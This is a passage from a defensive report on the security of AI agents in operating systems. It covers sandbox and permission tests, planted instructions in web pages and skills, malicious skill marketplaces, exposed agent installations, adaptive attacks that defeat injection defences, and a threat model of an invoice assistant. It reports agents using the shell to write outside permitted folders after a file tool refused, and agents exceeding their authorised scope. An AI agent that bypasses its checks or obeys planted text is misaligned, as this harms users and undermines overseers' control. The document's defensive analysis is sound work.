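| Overwrite a file that someone else has just changed, using the agent's own file tool | Blocked | Went through | Went through |
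| Pass off a sub-agent's report as another sender's | Blocked | Went through | Blocked |
| Stop a background task | Reports success, but the task keeps running | Works | No tool for it |
| Print a secret from another of the user's processes, on request | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Most of the failures happened because the agent's software puts its checks in individual tools, and the shell can bypass them. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was misleading the agent, which was only completing its task. Codex CLI's stricter modes use a sandbox that the kernel enforces, while Claude Code's rely on asking the user for permission.

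The forged message is possible because each agent saves a record of its sessions and loads it when the user resumes work, without checking who wrote it. An attacker who can write to those files can plant a message that the model receives as the user's. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own records. Li and colleagues don't regard forging a message as an exploit by itself, because it takes write access to the user's files, but planted text could lead an agent to use the access it already has.

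Several protections worked in these tests. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each have a second model approve or refuse actions. When the researchers made that model's replies fail in five ways, both agents blocked the action every time. The researchers did not try to trick the second model into approving something harmful, even though that model receives text the agent controls. In 45 runs, sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, always had the same access as the agent that started them. They gained no extra access, but a helper that only needs to read one file can still do everything its parent can.

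In some tests the model compensated for a missing check. None of the agents stops a shell command from overwriting a colleague's fresh edit, but in 99 valid runs the real model always preserved the edit, usually because it read the file again first. Such habits help users, but a different model or a planted instruction could change them. The number of runs is also small. As Li and colleagues note, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The same formula gives a lower limit of about 84% for the 20 of 20 in the Android study.

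### A web page that started programs on the computer

Microsoft (2026) found a chain of flaws, named AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for experimenting with agents. The tool runs a service on the developer's computer that can start other programs. If the developer also ran an agent that browsed the web, a malicious page could use that service to start any program the attacker chose.

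Three mistakes together made this possible. First, the service relied on a check that accepted connections only from pages on the same computer. This check keeps out a hostile website in a person's browser, but Microsoft found that the agent's browser, which ran on that computer, passed it. Second, the login system skipped the service's address on the assumption that the service would check callers itself, which it did not. Third, the service started whatever program the request named, without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

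In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to summarise a web page, and Calculator opened on the desktop. The page's own code made the connection, so the model only had to open the page, as the developer had asked, and didn't have to follow any instruction on it.

The maintainers fixed the flaws after Microsoft's researchers reported them. The service now stores the details of which program to start on the server, and requests to it go through the normal login check. Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable code had never been in a release on the Python Package Index, where most users get the tool. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this for the stable version but found the code in two pre-release versions there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Probably few people were at risk, since they had to choose a development version and run a browsing agent alongside it.

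### OpenClaw installations open to the internet

OpenClaw's developers meant its control interface to be used from the computer it runs on, but many people made theirs reachable from the internet. Censys, which scans the internet for connected systems, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that it found 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026. Less than a week earlier, there were around 1,000. It notes that most of the installations still required an access token before a visitor could do anything.

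Other counts are higher. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed deployments in the company's first 24 hours of scanning, with 35.4% flagged as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, of which over 15,000 were directly exploitable. That is about 3%, less than a tenth of SecurityScorecard's share, so the scans almost certainly used different definitions. Both sets of figures indicate that thousands of machines were open to attack, but they can't be combined to measure growth over time.

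An open installation can be dangerous because it stores credentials for the user's other accounts. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of open OpenClaw control interfaces in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected apps from the configuration file and gained full control of the container running the agent by typing requests into the chat.

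Flaws in OpenClaw's own code added to the risk. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A co-ordinated audit produced the first 73, and another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging the first repairs. Each advisory records a reported flaw, so the total partly reflects how many people were looking and doesn't measure how many flaws attackers used.

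### Malicious skills

Criminals have used marketplaces for skills, the extensions users add to an agent, to spread malware. The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February 2026. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs on macOS and Windows that collected saved passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts. They needed only one text file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

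Estimates of the proportion of skills that are malicious vary more than a hundredfold. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace, which implies about 4,000 skills in total at the time. Scans of larger collections give much lower proportions.

| Scan | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier study of public registries, cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
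| *MalSkills* (2026), seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), ClawHub on 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

Much of the gap probably comes from a few publishers uploading many malicious skills to a marketplace that was still small. Two accounts had published 88% of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits*. By 15 July, all of theirs had disappeared from ClawHub, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there. The confirmed numbers are minimums because people reviewed only the skills that a program had flagged. Adding the numbers together would count some skills twice because the scans overlap. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, found that the same attackers often republish a skill under a new name.

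The marketplaces' own checks missed many malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already scanned their contents or claimed to.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 of these skills from ClawHub and describes most of them as conventional malware packaged as skills. It finds that 607, or 86.3%, offered an ordinary-looking function but first required the user or agent to install a supposed prerequisite. A few used methods specific to agents, such as rewriting the agent's description of its own identity and goals. The laboratory tests concentrate on planted text, false screens and weak internal checks, whereas known criminal attacks have mostly relied on someone installing a program that then runs with the user's access. A sandbox around the agent would limit both kinds of attack, provided that the prerequisite runs inside it.

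### Evidence of harm to users

ClawHavoc is the best evidence that agents have harmed their users. The programs it distributed were working credential stealers, and anyone who ran one probably lost passwords or keys. But the investigators counted skills on offer, not thefts, and the download figures don't show how many victims there were because the attackers had inflated them. The scans of open installations don't measure harm either. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner predicted that someone would assemble these installations into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The researcher in MITRE's account did reach real users' credentials, but only to demonstrate the danger.

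The evidence shows only that the subtler attacks are feasible, because researchers controlled the tests of Doubao, the coding agents and AutoJack, as well as the Android study. In 2026, developers also reported that their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests, even though no attacker was steering them.

Few victims are known, but this is weak evidence that few exist. A message sent by a misled agent looks like the user's own, and the user may never connect a stolen password with a skill installed weeks earlier. The agent's logs may also be unreliable evidence for investigators, since Pirch and colleagues could alter the log files of three of the four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw).

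## Is it worth hardening the system before attacks become common?

Operating system makers could reasonably wait, since there are so few known victims. Hardening takes engineering time, breaks some apps and can make agents less convenient, and nobody knows how many attacks it would prevent. The argument for acting now is that waiting makes the system harder to fix later and leaves users exposed until it is fixed. Much of this argument holds up, but the evidence is poor for one popular version of it, which claims that late fixes always cost many times more.

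### Why delay can be costly

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the weaknesses of agents lie deeper than coding errors, which a developer can patch without changing the rest of the program. Security engineers normally build on a small trusted component that behaves the same way every time, such as a processor feature that never runs memory marked as data. In an agent, the model takes over part of this role, but its behaviour is probabilistic. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

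Makers also can't simply stop outside text from changing an agent's behaviour, because agents learn how to use tools from the tools' documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with web browsers, which constantly run code from strangers' websites. Browser makers made that tolerable by adding sandboxes and rules about which data each script may read. Agents have no reliable equivalent yet, partly because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from. Patching individual attacks won't provide one, because it requires a change to the design.

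A design becomes harder to change as more software relies on it. Apple meant Full Disk Access for backup apps, but other developers came to use it, and Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* reports that Apple now plans further controls. The same could happen with agents. If developers build popular assistants on unrestricted screen reading and simulated taps, limiting either one later will break products that people use every day.

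Permissions add to the difficulty because many last until someone withdraws them. Suppose the user in the invoice task lets her assistant read the whole mailbox, and a year later the system's maker introduces a narrower permission that covers only invoices. The maker can either leave her old permission in place, and the risk with it, or cancel it, in which case her assistant stops working and she may blame the update. The problem is smaller when few people have granted such access.

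### How quickly attackers can use a flaw

Waiting is safer if defenders have time to react once attacks begin. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence that they will have less time. AISI gives models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the length grows 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months and about 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

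These figures have large uncertainties. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure their limits. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process per task, so the results understate what it could do with a higher cap. In a separate test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defences, and the model started with access to it. AISI does not claim to know how the results carry over to defended systems.

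Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested more directly how quickly flaws can be exploited. Attackers can use a security patch to find the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone who has not yet installed the patch at risk. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits. It finished the first within an hour of the patch becoming available, 18 days before the Firefox release that contained the fix. The Decoder reports that all eight took about twelve hours, and that among Anthropic's other models, Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Such work previously took weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic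 was testing its own models, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the test.

Attackers were already getting faster before these models appeared. Google's threat analysts measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released. A user who installs every update immediately can still be attacked before the patch exists, but a change that removes the whole class of flaw would protect her.

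AI probably explains little of that fall so far. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. One sign of change came in May 2026, when Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which its analysts believe an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw with no patch. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks finding it may have prevented that.

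For agents, faster exploitation matters most in the ordinary software around the model, since attackers could already write planted instructions quickly in plain language. OpenClaw alone has had hundreds of security advisories, and an attacker with a capable model can use each repair to help develop an exploit. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but a repair only protects people after they install it.

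### What happened with Android and Windows

Google's work on memory-safety flaws in Android is the best-documented case of removing a class of flaws from an operating system. These flaws let a program read or write memory it should not, and attackers can often use them to take control. They are common in C and C++ code because those languages leave much of the checking to the programmer. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone.

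Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The share was below 20% by 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common.

The drop was large even though most of Android's code was still in the older languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. As code ages, people find and fix its flaws, and the number left declines exponentially. If a flaw survives 2.5 years on average, the fraction left after five years is e^(−5/2.5), or about 14%, so new code has about 7.4 times the density of flaws of five-year-old code. Google calculated that ratio from flaw lifetimes in Android and its Chromium browser project. Lifetimes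 from an outside study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4. With either ratio, changing how programmers write new code removes the main source of flaws, and normal maintenance reduces the number in old code.

The change also seems to have made development faster. Vander Stoep reports that Rust code spends about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line. That estimate rests on a single flaw that developers caught before release, in about five million lines of Rust, so the exact ratio is uncertain. These figures all come from Google, which has promoted the change, but the decline over six years is too large to dismiss as chance.

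Android's history is an imperfect guide to agents for two reasons. First, Google acted after years of damage from a well-understood class of flaw, so its success is evidence for prevention over patching but weaker evidence for acting before attacks are common. Second, old permissions don't decline as old flaws do, because programmers find and fix flaws in old code, while few users review permissions they granted years ago. If a platform maker applied new rules only to newly installed agents, the old permissions would remain dangerous unless they expired.

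After a run of serious flaws in its products, Microsoft held a "security push" in early 2002, when Windows Server 2003 was already in testing. Lipner and Howard, who worked on the push at Microsoft, describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) how teams trained all their developers, listed likely threats and searched the code for flaws. The teams also turned off features that most users did not need. Work on the new system nearly stopped during the training, according to ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). InternetNews put the cost at $100 million in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*.

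Lipner and Howard say the push squeezed work that belonged in every stage of development into a short period, which seriously affected schedules. Microsoft therefore turned the push into a permanent process, which it launched in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*.

In its first year, Windows Server 2003 needed fewer bulletins about serious flaws than Windows 2000 had. Its web server needed one such bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard warn that these samples are small. Their observation about Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large update to the desktop system, is the most relevant to agents. Changes that Microsoft had planned but not yet made public blocked a significant number of flaws that outsiders then reported in earlier versions, so the hardening stopped attacks that its designers had not yet heard of.

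*What security push?*, written in 2007 at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, accepts that Microsoft's code had improved. But it points out that Windows Vista, developed under the new process, contained a flaw very similar to one Microsoft had known about for years. It treats security as a continuing need that a single campaign can't meet. Microsoft replied to such doubts with its own count, which put Vista on course for about 50% fewer vulnerabilities than Windows XP Service Pack 2, even though Vista had more code. Both points can be true, and a lower rate of flaws is worth having even though an attacker needs only one.

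It is hard to say whether the $100 million was well spent. The CERIAS article cites an unconfirmed estimate from a Microsoft employee that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million. If that is right, the push would have paid for itself by preventing about 100 major flaws, not counting any losses to customers.

### Do late fixes cost many times more?

Advocates of early investment often say that an error costs 10, 50 or 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. If this were generally true, it would almost be reason enough to harden the system early. The usual source is a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, who drew on large projects of the 1970s. A plausible explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals.

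Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim and found little evidence for most versions of it. Of the nine "studies" cited in one widely used table, only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise. Menzies and colleagues also found other reports based on real projects, including two from Toshiba and IBM with ratios above 100 to 1, but could not obtain the underlying data.

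They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when each error arose, when it was removed and how long the fix took. The researchers compared fix times for errors that arose at the same stage but were removed at different stages. Nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant. The one exception was for errors made in planning, where the median rose from 8 minutes to 24 when they were removed during tests of individual components. For errors made while writing code, the median was 10 minutes in early review and 16 in the final tests with users.

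The study doesn't show that late fixes are always easy. Half the projects had six people or fewer and lasted about two months or less. All used a development method intended to catch errors early, and two of the researchers work for the organization that promotes it. The records also stop before delivery, so they exclude the work of getting a repair to users. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for the basic architecture of a large system, where an early decision can become too hard to reverse.

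An operating system's permission rules are that kind of architecture, because thousands of apps from other companies rely on them. The missing login check in AutoGen Studio was closer to the errors in the study, and its maintainers could fix it without asking anyone else to change anything. A platform maker should therefore estimate the cost of delay from the number of apps and users a change would affect, rather than from a standard multiplier.

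### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation combines these considerations. Let E be the cost of hardening now. Let p be the chance of serious exploitation without hardening, and q the chance with it, over the same period. If serious exploitation happens, users and companies lose L before the maker can respond, and the maker then has to spend F redesigning the system.

Without early hardening, the expected cost is p(F + L). With it, the expected cost is E + q(F + L), because some attacks may still succeed. Acting now is cheaper if

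E < (p − q)(F + L).

The right-hand side is the expected benefit. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not estimate the cost or risk of any real system.

| Situation | E | F | L | p | q | Expected benefit | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 10 | 30 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 15.6 | Yes |
| Lower risk | 10 | 30 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.5 | No |
| Higher risk, redesign no dearer later | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 13.2 | Yes |
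| Lower risk, twice the loss | 10 | 30 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Higher risk, users lose 8 in convenience | 18 | 30 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 15.6 | No |

The third row drops the assumption that late fixes cost more, and acting early is still worthwhile. When the possible loss is much larger than the cost of the redesign, whether late fixes cost more hardly affects the answer. How far hardening reduces the chance of an attack matters more. With E = 10, F = 30 and L = 100, hardening has to reduce that chance by at least 7.7 percentage points (10/130) to break even.

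Faster exploitation can raise both p and L, because more attackers succeed and they have longer to do damage before a repair arrives. But it doesn't strengthen the case for a measure that blocks only last year's attacks, because q rises along with p and the benefit stays the same.

The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the maker pays most of E while users bear much of L. A measure can therefore be worthwhile for society but unattractive to the maker.

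### Objections to acting early

Nobody can predict attacks on agents well enough to estimate p and q reliably. ClawHavoc, for example, used ordinary malware, not the subtler attacks that most laboratory tests examined. Methods change in other kinds of computer crime too. Kutscher reports that e-mail phishing accounted for only 6% of intrusions in 2025, while telephone phishing rose to 11%.

This is a good reason to distrust defences against one predicted attack, but a weaker objection to limits on what an agent can reach, since these reduce the damage from planted text, a malicious skill or a mistake. A maker can also use the formula to calculate how much a measure must reduce risk to justify its cost. Judging whether a sandbox would prevent one serious incident in fifty is often easier than forecasting the number of incidents.

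Early effort may also go into the wrong defenses. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it is still unclear at which level a system should check an agent's actions. Rules about clicks and keystrokes break when an app moves a button, and rules about the user's broad intention are hard to enforce. Much of a company's work on detailed rules for clicks will be wasted if agents then switch to declared interfaces. Boundaries around files, network connections and user accounts are a safer place to start, because an agent's actions have to pass through them whichever route it takes to an app. But they won't stop every misuse inside an app.

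A third argument for delay is that waiting brings information. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the higher-risk and lower-risk cases in the table are equally likely, and that a year's wait would reveal which is true. Hardening now gives an average net benefit of 1.05, the mean of 5.6 and −3.5. Waiting, and then hardening only if the risk proves high, gives an average of 2.8 if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. So waiting is better in this example unless the delay loses more than 3.5 (about 22%) of the 15.6 benefit in the higher-risk case.

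An attack during the year can use up that margin, and one becomes more likely if attackers' abilities grow as fast as AISI measured. The spread of apps and permissions can also use it up by making the later change more expensive. Waiting may not provide the information either, since many victims would never learn that an agent was involved. A maker that waits should at least record what agents do, or it will face the same uncertainty a year later.

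The hardest objection to answer is that restrictions make agents less useful. Barring an assistant from some apps, as with Doubao, rules out whole tasks, and an assistant that asks for approval at every step saves little time. Android's use of Rust doesn't answer this objection, because it changed how developers wrote the system without removing any functions for users. Restrictions on agents affect users directly, so the lost convenience belongs in E, and it can reverse the decision, as the last row of the table shows.

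But the order of the changes matters, because a maker that starts with narrow access can widen it when users have a good reason without breaking existing apps, while restricting broad access later means taking away something already granted. This favours strict initial settings with a clear way to relax them, although settings that are too strict may push people towards less protected agents.

### Measures that pay under most forecasts

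In the illustrative model, a measure that costs 2 is worth taking if it lowers the chance of serious exploitation by just over 1.5 percentage points. One that costs 40 would have to lower it by about 31 points, which is impossible if the initial chance is only 20%. The measures to take first are therefore low-cost, easy to relax and useful against several kinds of attack. Five measures fit this description reasonably well.

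| Measure | Why the early cost is modest | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Run new agents in a sandbox by default | Current systems already have sandboxes | Planted text, malicious skills and mistakes |
| Give each agent its own account or identity | Windows already does this in a preview | Separate rules for the agent, and tracing its actions |
| Make an agent's permissions expire | Fewer apps and habits depend on permanent access now than will later | Forgotten access |
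| Require local services to check who is calling | It is ordinary engineering | Hostile web pages and apps |
| Keep logs that the agent can't alter | Logs take no abilities away from the agent | Investigating incidents and deciding what to harden next |

None of these prevents a misled assistant from sending an invoice to the wrong person through an app it is allowed to use. To stop that, the system must compare each action with the task the user gave. Christodorescu and colleagues list automatically deriving the rules for this comparison from a user's request as an open research problem, so both the effort required and the benefit are uncertain. Building the check for every app is hard to justify on present evidence. A trial limited to actions such as payments and messages to new recipients would take much less work and cover some of the cases where a single wrong action does the most harm.

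## How can flaws be found before attackers find them?

A maker that wants to check only the most dangerous actions can identify them with a threat model, a written account of what an attacker might want from a system, where the attacker could get in and what could happen as a result. A team can write one before building the agent, because it doesn't require a working attack. Engineers can then run tests and inspect the code to find out which of these dangers are real.

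### A threat model of the invoice task

The safest threat model assumes nothing about how well the AI model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component and aims to prevent forbidden actions and data flows whatever their cause. Such a threat model covers mistakes as well as attacks, and it stays valid when the developer switches models.

The team begins by listing the principals (those who may instruct the agent), the private data and the ways data can leave. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks the sources of an agent's instructions, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator, user and environment (everything the agent reads). Most agents treat text from the environment as highly trusted, though it should rank last. In the invoice task, only the assistant's maker and the user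 should be able to give orders, not the colleague, the suppliers or anyone else who can send her mail. The private data includes her mail, documents and contacts, the suppliers' bank details, the assistant's memory and any saved passwords. Data can leave by message or e-mail, through a spreadsheet that other people can open, and through the web if the assistant has a browser or a shell.

Next, the team marks every point where untrusted content enters. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this by sorting the tools that fetch data. In an e-mail agent, it trusts the tools that fetch contacts and drafts, because the mail program manages that data itself, but not tools whose data outsiders can influence. For the invoice assistant, untrusted content can enter through message bodies, attachments, subject lines, sender names, replies from the colleague, cells that others filled in and the descriptions of third-party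 tools. It can also enter through the assistant's memory, because a note there may come from an earlier invoice, and through the contact list if the mail app fills it in from signatures in incoming messages.

The team then traces paths from each of these points to actions that send data out, move money, delete something or run a program. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests yes-or-no checks to look for along the way: whether text is safe to place among trusted instructions, whether a value is safe to pass to something that will execute it, and whether an action stays inside its permitted folder and size. A path is open wherever the software skips one of these checks.

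The team has to track data as well as commands, because an agent can leak private data while doing only what the user asked. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to e-mail a debugging report to a teammate, and the report contains private data.

Finally, the team ranks the paths by how much harm they do and whether anyone can reverse it.

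| Path in the invoice task | Harm | Can the user undo it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text → assistant collects other mail → message to a stranger | Loss of private correspondence | No | 1 |
| False bank details on an invoice → spreadsheet → user pays the wrong account | Loss of money | Easily before the payment, sometimes after it | 2 |
| Planted text → note in memory → total goes to a stranger every month | A small leak that repeats | Only future leaks, by deleting the note | 3 |
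| "Total" that is really a formula → spreadsheet evaluates it | Altered cells, possibly a leak | Altered cells yes, a leak no | 4 |
| Supplier's bank details go to the colleague along with the sum | A leak to one known person | No, but she can ask the colleague to delete them | 5 |
| Assistant deletes invoices it has entered | Missing records | Usually, from the deleted mail | 6 |
| Wrong sum reaches the colleague | Confusion | Yes, with a correction | 7 |

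The order is a matter of judgement, and a company that pays large invoices might put the false bank details first. The table leaves out likelihood because a team has little basis for estimating it before testing.

Its main use is to show where one change blocks several paths. The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways to limit an attack through e-mail: accept mail only from trusted senders, narrow the agent's access to the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. Limiting recipients would block the first and third paths regardless of the planted text. Trusting only certain senders is weaker here because an attacker may have taken over a real supplier's account. Neither measure would catch false bank details sent from that account, so the second path needs a separate check before payment.

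A threat model covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by using a textbook checklist, which can reveal that a protection is missing altogether, while a list of known attacks can't. Even so, they identified five problems for which operating systems have no ready defence. For example, an agent's errors arrive as text, which the model reads like any other text.

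### What the other methods find and miss

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attack exercise | Unexpected combinations of small weaknesses | Anything the team lacks the time or imagination to try |
| Automated tests that adapt to the defence | Wordings that get past a particular defence | Harm that the scoring does not count |
| Analysis of permission combinations | Pairs of private source and outward channel | Misuse inside a single permitted app |
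| Code analysis | A missing check between an input and a dangerous operation | Behaviour that depends on the model's choices |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong actions that crash nothing |
| Formal verification | Any departure from a specification | Mistakes in the specification or the assumptions |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that insiders overlooked | Flaws outside the rules, or worth more to a criminal |

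Analyzing permission combinations takes the least work of these methods. A program can list every source an agent may read and every channel it may use, and do so again whenever the user installs a tool. It flags many pairs of sources and channels that no attacker could use, so someone still has to trace the path between them.

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. It is good at exposing flaws in ordinary software, but it can run a line of code many times without testing every condition under which that line can fail. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line that automated tools had reached five million times. Fuzzing is also a poor way to look for leaks by an agent, because the mail app doesn't crash when the agent sends a file to a stranger.

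A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. They have different skills and habits from the company's own staff, but they look for flaws that earn a payment. A bounty for the Linux kernel won't attract reports about an assistant that messages the wrong colleague unless the rules count that as a flaw.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is the only method in the table that can rule out a whole class of flaws in a piece of code. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel, or a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the code meets it, using a program to check each step. According to the seL4 project, the proof also implies that the kernel has no buffer overflows, memory leaks or several other common programming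 errors.

The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the code that starts the machine and some parts written in assembly language. Its developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof. Another proof shows that the kernel does not leak secrets between programs, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that this one does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels and a version for several processor cores as ongoing work.

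Size is the other obstacle. The seL4 kernel had 8,830 lines of C, according to NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where it originated. Linux has more than 40 million lines, over 4,500 times as many. AI may make proofs less work to produce, since a proof checker rejects any wrong step a model generates. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general models recognised a theorem from seL4 but misapplied a technique needed to prove it, so the researchers built a system that combines a specially trained model with conventional tools. Newer models may need less help.

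A verified kernel would not stop the planted invoice, because the specification lets the user's programs read the user's files. Verification must also cover the rules for the agent, and those rules can be wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks each of an agent's actions against a formal policy, but its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

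### How to read the result of an attack test

If a team makes 100 independent attempts to mislead the assistant and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation.

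An attacker can also try many times. Even at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

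A system can therefore block all 100 attacks in a test even if 100 real attempts would almost certainly defeat it. An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, an attacker who sends the same invoice to 10,000 of its users can expect about 100 victims.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and come from the same mix of attacks that criminals will use. Testers who run one planted text 100 times learn how the agent responds to that text, but little about how it responds to other wordings. The measured success rate also depends on how testers define success. An attack that works in 20% of attempts will work at least once in three attempts 49% of the time. Testers should also give the agent ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail would resist every planted invoice but be useless.

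### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

Many developers test a defence with a published collection of attacks. The defence may have been designed or trained with those attacks in mind, while a real attacker will change the wording until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop planted instructions or users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

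A program can search for flaws by trial and error on a large scale. It proposes an attack, scores how close it came to succeeding and uses the score to choose the next one. In one study, these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that emphasise the user's request, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. In a competition held as part of the same study, more than 500 human participants succeeded in every scenario where the fixed attacks had failed.

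Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power, and they warn that attack success rates can't be compared between defences because the tests differed. A criminal who can't see the defence's responses would find the same search harder. But the study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will last. Reports would be more useful if they stated how many attempts the testers made, whether they knew how the defence worked and whether they adapted their attacks to it.

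The same applies to rules outside the model, except that testers look for a way around the rule instead of a persuasive wording. If the assistant is allowed to message only one colleague, testers might check whether it can put the data in a calendar invitation or a shared spreadsheet. Once they find such a gap, engineers can close it with a fix that works however an attacker words the request.

### AI in the search for flaws in system software

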